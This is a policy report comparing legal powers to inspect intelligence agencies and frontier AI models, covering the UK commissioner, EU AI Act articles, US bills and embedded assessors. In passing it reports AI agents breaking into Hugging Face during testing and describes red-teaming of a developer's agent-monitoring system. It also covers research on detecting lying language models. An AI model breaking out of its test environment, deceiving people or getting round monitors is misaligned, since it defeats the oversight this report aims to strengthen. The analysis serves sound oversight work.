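Besides the parliamentary committee, Britain has a judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who checks how the intelligence agencies and the police use their surveillance powers. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the post, which replaced three earlier watchdogs. One of these was the Intelligence Services Commissioner. When Sir Mark Waller held that office, he satisfied himself about GCHQ largely by talking to its staff.

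Section 235 of the act gives the Commissioner much stronger powers than the committee has. Officials must provide whatever documents and information the Commissioner requires. They must also give any assistance needed for an inspection, including access to their computer systems. The duty extends to telephone and internet companies that carry out surveillance for the government. Cabinet ministers can block a request from the committee but have no general power to block one from the Commissioner.

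The Commissioner's inspectors visit the agencies, examine samples of warrants and surveillance records, and question the people who made the decisions. The Commissioner also leads a group of senior judges who must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect, except in urgent cases. The office can therefore stop new surveillance as well as review past surveillance. Neither NSIRA nor AISI has a comparable power over the bodies it examines.

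The act also requires the Commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel of scientists and other specialists, who advise on how new technology changes surveillance and how surveillance can intrude less on privacy. Panel members have their own right to demand information from the agencies.

The Commissioner is less independent when it comes to money and staff. The home secretary, who is responsible for MI5, provides these resources after consulting the Commissioner. The Prime Minister can also leave passages out of the published annual report, but must tell Parliament that something is missing.

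In the most serious failure under the Commissioner's oversight, MI5 copied intercepted material into parts of its computer system where it could not properly control who saw the data or make sure that staff deleted it on time. Meanwhile, judges were approving warrants on the understanding that MI5 had adequate safeguards. People inside MI5 knew of the risk well before the agency told the Commissioner in February 2019. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had held some of this material unlawfully and that the failings went back to late 2014.

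The Commissioner had been entitled to inspect those systems since taking over in 2017, but MI5 had not told the Commissioner of any reason to inspect them. The home secretary's department had information pointing to compliance problems at MI5 from late 2016, and the tribunal found that the department had failed to make adequate enquiries. The fault lay in how the computers stored and deleted the data, so a lawyer could read every warrant and find nothing wrong. An engineer who followed a few intercepted messages through the system might have found the fault. The case therefore supports sending technical staff on routine inspections as well as having them available to give advice.

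### What the EU can demand from a developer

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main example of a legal right of access to frontier AI models. It applies to general-purpose models placed on the European market, with extra duties for the most capable ones, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, does the supervising. A request for access would normally go through several stages:

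1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, an informal exchange about matters such as its own tests and safeguards.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can formally request the technical documents that the act obliges developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must give its purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
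3. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.
4. For an evaluation, the Commission can require access through an application programming interface, the channel that software uses to put questions to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
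5. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for deliberately or negligently refusing access, ignoring a request or supplying misleading information. The Commission can also go further than AISI after a bad result, because Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, and even to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

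Article 92 doesn't mention a model's weights or a helpful-only version without safeguards. Source code contains the instructions for building or running a model, but what the model has learned is stored in its weights. "Further appropriate technical means" could cover both the weights and a helpful-only version, but a developer might contest that, much as the RCMP contested a missing phrase.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, has a similar gap. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues proposed a definition for each. Black-box access with little background information would be best practice and might suit a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would be the state of the art. White-box access would count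 as more innovative and might suit a model with a sudden jump in ability. Their interpretation does not bind the AI Office, but it shows how much the access considered "appropriate" could vary.

### What EU officials must keep secret

Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the act, to protect trade secrets and source code. Officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. Experts whom the Commission appoints have the same duty.

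Unlike the contracts that OpenAI has used, this duty does not make every discovery about an unreleased model the developer's confidential information, and it refers to the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets law that protect people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. But Articles 91 and 92 do not require the AI Office to publish its evaluations, and a cautious official could treat much of an evaluation as a trade secret. Europeans might therefore learn less from a compulsory evaluation than they have from METR's voluntary ones.

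### When the EU powers took effect

The confidentiality duty and the developers' basic obligations took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It mainly wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It also proposed giving the AI Office more authority over products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, but did not propose changing the start date for Articles 91 and 92.

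It is unclear whether the AI Office had used either power by early December 2026, four months after both took effect. The act does not require the office to announce requests, so a developer could be answering one without the public knowing. The powers may also have made developers more willing to cooperate during the informal stage, which would be even harder for outsiders to detect.

The law is weakest on timing. It does not make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and a consultation, a formal request and a deadline could easily take longer than the few weeks between a model's completion and its launch. It is also unclear whether the law helps with a model that a developer keeps out of Europe. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations, so the AI Office might have had no stronger right of access to it than AISI did.

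### Whether compulsion ends candour

British ministers have argued that developers tell AISI more because the arrangement is voluntary. There is some evidence on this from Canada, where intelligence agencies have had a legal duty to give overseers access for more than seven years.

In 2021 NSIRA examined how CSIS obtained legal advice and applied for warrants. It held dozens of confidential interviews with employees of CSIS and the justice department, and reported that these revealed problems it would not otherwise have heard about. The employees described a frustrating advice process and a unit in crisis. CSIS kept NSIRA informed of official approvals for collecting certain datasets, although the law did not require it to.

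But other bodies volunteered little. NSIRA had to send the defence department repeated requests to make sure its answers were complete. CSIS itself did not provide several kinds of document that NSIRA requested that year beyond what the law required it to report. Candour varied a good deal between agencies under the same law, and even within CSIS, which suggests that a legal duty neither ensures candour nor prevents it.

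The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because Canadian intelligence officers are public servants, with no shareholders or rivals to worry about. A developer facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros has a strong reason to let lawyers write its answers. The EU's structured dialogue may reduce this problem by letting engineers talk to officials before a formal request, but a careful company will know that what its engineers say could lead to one.

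Protecting the people who talk to overseers would help. The Canadian interviews were confidential, but an AI developer's employees who speak to the AI Office may worry about losing their jobs, given that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and the other researchers.

### Knowing what to ask for

A right to see any document is of limited use to an overseer who doesn't know the document exists. NSIRA found that Canada's defence department and armed forces kept information in more than 180 electronic repositories, with different rules for storing it. A reviewer could ask a reasonable question and receive an honest answer drawn from the wrong repositories. NSIRA considered giving the department exact search terms and then questioning officials about how they had searched.

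That takes people who understand databases, and overseers rarely have many of them. At the time of its 2020 report, NSIRA had seven staff reviewing CSE, including a manager, and lawyers also helped. CSE had 2,992 full-time employees in March 2021, or more than 400 for each reviewer, by Parsons's figures. In 2022, NSIRA expanded its Technology Directorate and began its first review led by technical staff, who traced information that CSIS collects under a warrant throughout its life in the agency's systems. This kind of check might have exposed MI5's problem earlier.

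With NSIRA's legal powers, Senator Rockefeller could have obtained the legal opinion and the technical documents. But without experts of his own, he would still have depended on officials to explain them.

An official at the AI Office could end up in the same position. Suppose the official demands the results of a developer's tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and receives a complete and accurate report with low scores. A specialist would ask how many attempts the model had at each task, which tools it could use, and whether the developer had tried to train it to do better, because more attempts, better tools or further training could turn a low score into a high one. An official who didn't know to ask these questions would have no reason to use the legal right to have them answered.

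Article 92 partly provides for this by letting the Commission hire outside experts. Few people are qualified, fewer still are independent of the developers, as the law requires, and the Commission has to find them quickly enough for the results to matter. It would do better to employ some specialists permanently, because someone has to recognise that a reassuring answer under Article 91 is inadequate before the Commission will consider ordering an evaluation.

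## Proposals of 2026 for AI testers: legal powers, resident assessors and outside checks

The European Union can order a developer to give officials access to a model, but CAISI can still only request it. During 2026, members of Congress drafted several bills to change this. Researchers also proposed ways for assessors to work inside AI companies and for outsiders to check the government's own tests. No federal bill on testing had become law by early December.

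### A legal footing for CAISI

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so a commerce secretary could shrink or close it without asking Congress. In February 2026 four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to give it a basis in law, according to MeriTalk. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, went before the science committee in June. It would also put CAISI's existing role into law and raise its annual funding from about $15 million to $20 million. Transformer reported that members tried to get more, but a procedural rule capped the funding at that level. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the same month, would have authorised $100 million, roughly what the British institute receives.

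With more money, CAISI could hire more staff and buy more computing power, so it would have less reason to defer to a developer. It would still need the developer's consent to test a model.

Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate CAISI from political influence. It would make the centre harder to abolish, but it might not protect the people who work there. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the commerce secretary would appoint the director. A law that only listed CAISI's duties would not have stopped the White House from removing Collin Burns after four days, or officials from halting the centre's reports. To prevent such actions, Congress would have to limit the grounds for dismissal and require publication. Its power to restrict a president's dismissals is contested.

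Some lawmakers would rather move CAISI out of NIST because they worry that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The science committee's bill orders a study of such a move, and members have discussed the departments of Energy, War (formerly Defense) and State as alternatives. But the War Department wants to use these models, and the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving CAISI to either could easily replace one conflict of interest with another.

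### Three bills that would create a regulator

Three more ambitious proposals were before Congress in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Rule for releasing a model | Status in early December 2026 |
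|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Trahan has revised the July bill, H.R. 9925 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block it | Discussion draft released on 2 December |

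*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help because they wrote most of this legislation, though Trump could still veto it.

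### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary for AI security, according to Trahan's announcement on Capitol Releases. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders restricting a model even if the developer used it only internally, according to a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects. A revised version drops that restriction on stronger state laws, but Obernolte, the original Republican sponsor, has not formally joined it.

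The verifiers would need a government licence. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that they would compete to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Losing a licence would be a serious penalty, but the government would first have to discover the bad work. If it did so only after a model caused harm, a lenient verifier could prosper for years. With regular back-checks, like those in Gujarat, the government would find bad work sooner.

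Verifiers might also compete for clients by being lenient. The June draft required large developers to "retain a licensed IVO", or independent verification organisation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If a developer picks and pays its verifier, the arrangement is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. Conflict-of-interest rules could stop a verifier from owning shares in its client, but the verifier would still want to be hired again.

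To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises the accountants of listed companies. Each report would give its level on their four-step scale of assurance, with the first step as the minimum and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Readers could then tell whether a favourable report rested on deep checks or mainly on what the company had said.

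The July bill would protect verifiers and developers from some outside scrutiny. According to PolicyRisk (2026), it would exempt from the Freedom of Information Act the assessment reports and supporting material that the under secretary receives. Developers would have to give the regulator full copies but could keep sensitive material from everyone else. Protect Democracy's requests for the White House framework forced the government to list the records it was withholding. A similar request for a verifier's report would probably be refused before reaching that stage.

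Verifiers would also get broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without this immunity, few organisations might risk certifying a frontier model. But a careless verifier would then face little risk of being sued by people the model harmed, and would still want to keep its client.

### Release permits and government evaluators

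The MONITOR Act would change the consequences of refusing access by requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. They would then have a strong reason to let testers in and answer their questions. Hashim and colleagues suggest that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A formal system would at least let a company know in advance whom to ask.

Approval gives testers more influence, but it also means that a finding that now leads to an awkward conversation could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Developers would have more reason to lobby the regulator, and an official who wanted the product released would have more reason to pressure the testers. The bill also relies on verification organisations, so it could have the same problems as the FRONTIER Act if developers choose their own.

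Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would work for the government and have a legal right to be in the company, so they would depend less on developers for pay or access. They would test models before release and also before internal use, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a specified level of human oversight. It would impose civil penalties for violations and give companies "due process", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

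The bill's biggest weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Developers may release several generations of models in those 18 months. The bill would also give the final decision to a politician whose department promotes American industry. Even an evaluator entirely independent of the developer could have a superior who ignored its results.

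All three bills depend on the government having enough capable people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem about a framework that required CAISI to test models before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers could therefore release models before an understaffed tester had finished testing them. Without a deadline, though, the tester could delay a harmless product for months.

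### Who writes the rules and who must report

Developers are trying to influence the legislation too. In October Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. This is one critic's reading, and a company that knows the technology can offer useful advice on a bill. But circulating a draft bill is the kind of influence George Stigler had in mind in 1971, and it would affect every tester who later worked under the law.

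In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked Senate leaders to have the government set the standards and to make audits mandatory and independent. Their letter listed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserved attention but were not minimum demands. The June draft had a section on whistleblower protection, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Such a rule might protect an employee who reports a danger, but it might not cover someone like Tomek Korbak, who said he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR in the ordinary course of his job. To cover his case, a law would have to protect an employee's communication with an authorised assessor even when the employee was not reporting wrongdoing.

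A duty to report incidents has a similar gap. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the definition, which centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. A test result showing that a model could cause harm may not count as an incident either. The June draft went further and required a developer to report a potential hazard that its verifier found, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft applied to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and a company worried about its launch might choose to pay it rather than report the hazard.

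### Assessors who work inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outsiders roughly the access of an employee. They usually work in the developer's offices, where they can use internal systems, read logs and incident reports, and ask engineers what a strange result means. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. In Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the researchers set out how to turn such pilots into a regular practice:

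- The two sides agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before work starts. Assessors get whatever else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.
- The assessment runs continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents.
- Assessors publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer can remove sensitive information but cannot cut a finding because it is unflattering, and the assessors say whether any cut affects their conclusions.
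- A named senior employee has to respond to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and in the worst cases to the government.

The main strength of this design is that it makes assessors less dependent on the developer for information. Senator Rockefeller could ask only the people who briefed him, and METR's investigators at OpenAI in August had to stay within seven questions. A resident assessor could notice that engineers kept switching off a safety monitor and ask about it, even if nobody had thought to list the monitor beforehand.

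Embedding assessors does less to reduce their dependence on companies for access. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement, but a company can end such an arrangement unless a law or binding contract prevents it. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, supported independent monitors and wrote that legislation was needed to make every company have them. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Companies that choose their own auditors in a hurry will probably choose people they already know.

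### Identification, expertise and leaks

An assessor who spends a year in a developer's offices will eat with its engineers, learn its jargon and hear its side of every dispute first. The New York Fed also placed examiners inside banks, and David Beim's interviews suggested that some became too deferential. Continuous assessment makes deference more likely than a three-week visit does, though it also gives assessors time to learn where the problems are. One compromise would be to keep a permanent team at each company but rotate its members regularly. An outside reviewer could also check the team's findings, including those it chose to leave out. Charnock and colleagues suggest writing cooling-off periods into contracts, which would make a job with the developer less tempting but wouldn't stop assessors from coming to like its staff.

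Few people know enough to do this work, and many of them learned it at the companies they would assess. A long cooling-off period keeps out recent employees, whose knowledge is the most up to date, while a short one lets in people who still have friends and perhaps shares at those companies. Mixed teams would help, with former employees to explain the systems and people from security, biology or auditing to challenge them. Charnock and colleagues expect several organisations may have to share the work as it grows.

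Embedded assessors pose a greater risk of leaks than people who test a model over the internet, because they may see secrets a rival would want on a colleague's screen. Charnock and colleagues propose vetting assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, supervising them and limiting what they can take out of the building. They also point out that working on site can be safer than sending sensitive files elsewhere. This answers much of the objection, but the restrictions make the assessors somewhat less independent. If assessors must leave their notes on site and the developer supervises their work, the developer may be able to read their suspicions before they have tested them. The Senate staff had this problem on the CIA's network. As with test logs, the developer's security team could check the notes for trade secrets without showing them to the staff under review.

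### How much access to demand

More access helps some tests more than others, which matters to anyone drafting a legal right to it. When Goyal and colleagues tested an auditing program against a cheating developer, access to the model's internals was decisive, but their other two experiments gave different results.

In one experiment, the auditor had to estimate how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people, using 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. More queries and a larger auditing program improved the estimates more than deeper access did. In the other, the auditor had to spot lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the improvement came from access to a single internal layer, and further layers added little. For kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, a larger program helped, but deeper access did not always help.

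The researchers trained their auditors on examples with known answers, which a tester facing a new model often lacks. Still, their results suggest that a law should base a tester's access on the question the tester is trying to answer. A tester who wants to know how often a safeguard fails may learn more from a generous query limit than from access to the model's internals, and developers would probably resist that less. Access to the internals is necessary when a tester suspects the developer of deception.

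### Research centres to check the NSA's benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research and development centres to check how the NSA sets and applies its classified threshold. The government pays these centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to do long-term research. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from AI developers. They already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, which would keep the extra time and cost manageable.

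The plan guards well against the influence of developers' money and would give the NSA's specialists competent critics. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. The Federation counts the centres' existing relationships with security agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would save time, but a centre that relies on the agencies for its next contract may hesitate to call their benchmark flawed. Cleared agencies would also keep the final decision, and the public still could not see the benchmark or the criticism of it. Publishing whether the centre agreed with the NSA would reveal little about the tests.

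### A dangerous finding ten days before release

Suppose that ten days before a new model's launch, a tester finds that a version without safeguards can give an untrained person practical help with a biological weapon. The developer replies that the public version's filters will block such requests, and that the tester ran too few trials to be sure.

Under current American terms, a CAISI tester can report a concern to the developer and the centre's leaders, who can alert the commerce secretary, other agencies and the White House. The NSA's review would probably not help, because its benchmark measures hacking. The tester may not be free to ask a university biologist whether the developer is right, and CAISI is not publishing its assessments. Federal whistleblower law protects an employee who tells an inspector general about a substantial danger to public safety, but an inspector general cannot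 stop a launch.

The developer decides whether to release the model unless someone powerful intervenes. The government could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, but nothing obliges the commerce secretary to consider the finding or explain ignoring it. If the secretary does nothing, the model comes out on the tenth day and the public may never hear of the disagreement.

If the SAFE AI Act were in force, the tester would probably have been in the company for some time and might have found the problem earlier. The finding would go to the new regulator, and the commerce secretary could block the release. The developer could contest the decision, but ten days is very little time for that, so much would depend on what happened if nobody had decided by launch day. The release would have to wait if the model first had to meet the standard, but could go ahead if the secretary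 first had to prove the danger. The secretary could still side with the developer for political reasons, but Congress would know who had made the decision and could ask for the evidence behind it.

Under the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend, an embedded assessor would first take a warning to the senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or its safety committee. Both steps could fit into ten days. Board members might take the warning more seriously than the product team did, because they would have to answer for ignoring it, but they also have a duty to the company. If they let the launch go ahead, the assessor could go to the government, which under current law would have the same discretion as before.

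The public would hear about it in the next quarterly report, which could come about 80 days after the launch if the previous report had come out just before the discovery. The developer could remove details that would help someone make a weapon, but not the conclusion.

Either design could allow a quicker warning. The tester could have a right to announce, on the day of release, that it had raised a serious concern and the developer disagreed, without describing the danger. Hospitals, security agencies and other researchers would then know to look into the model. Criminals would also learn that it might be worth attacking, so the right should probably cover only the most serious findings.
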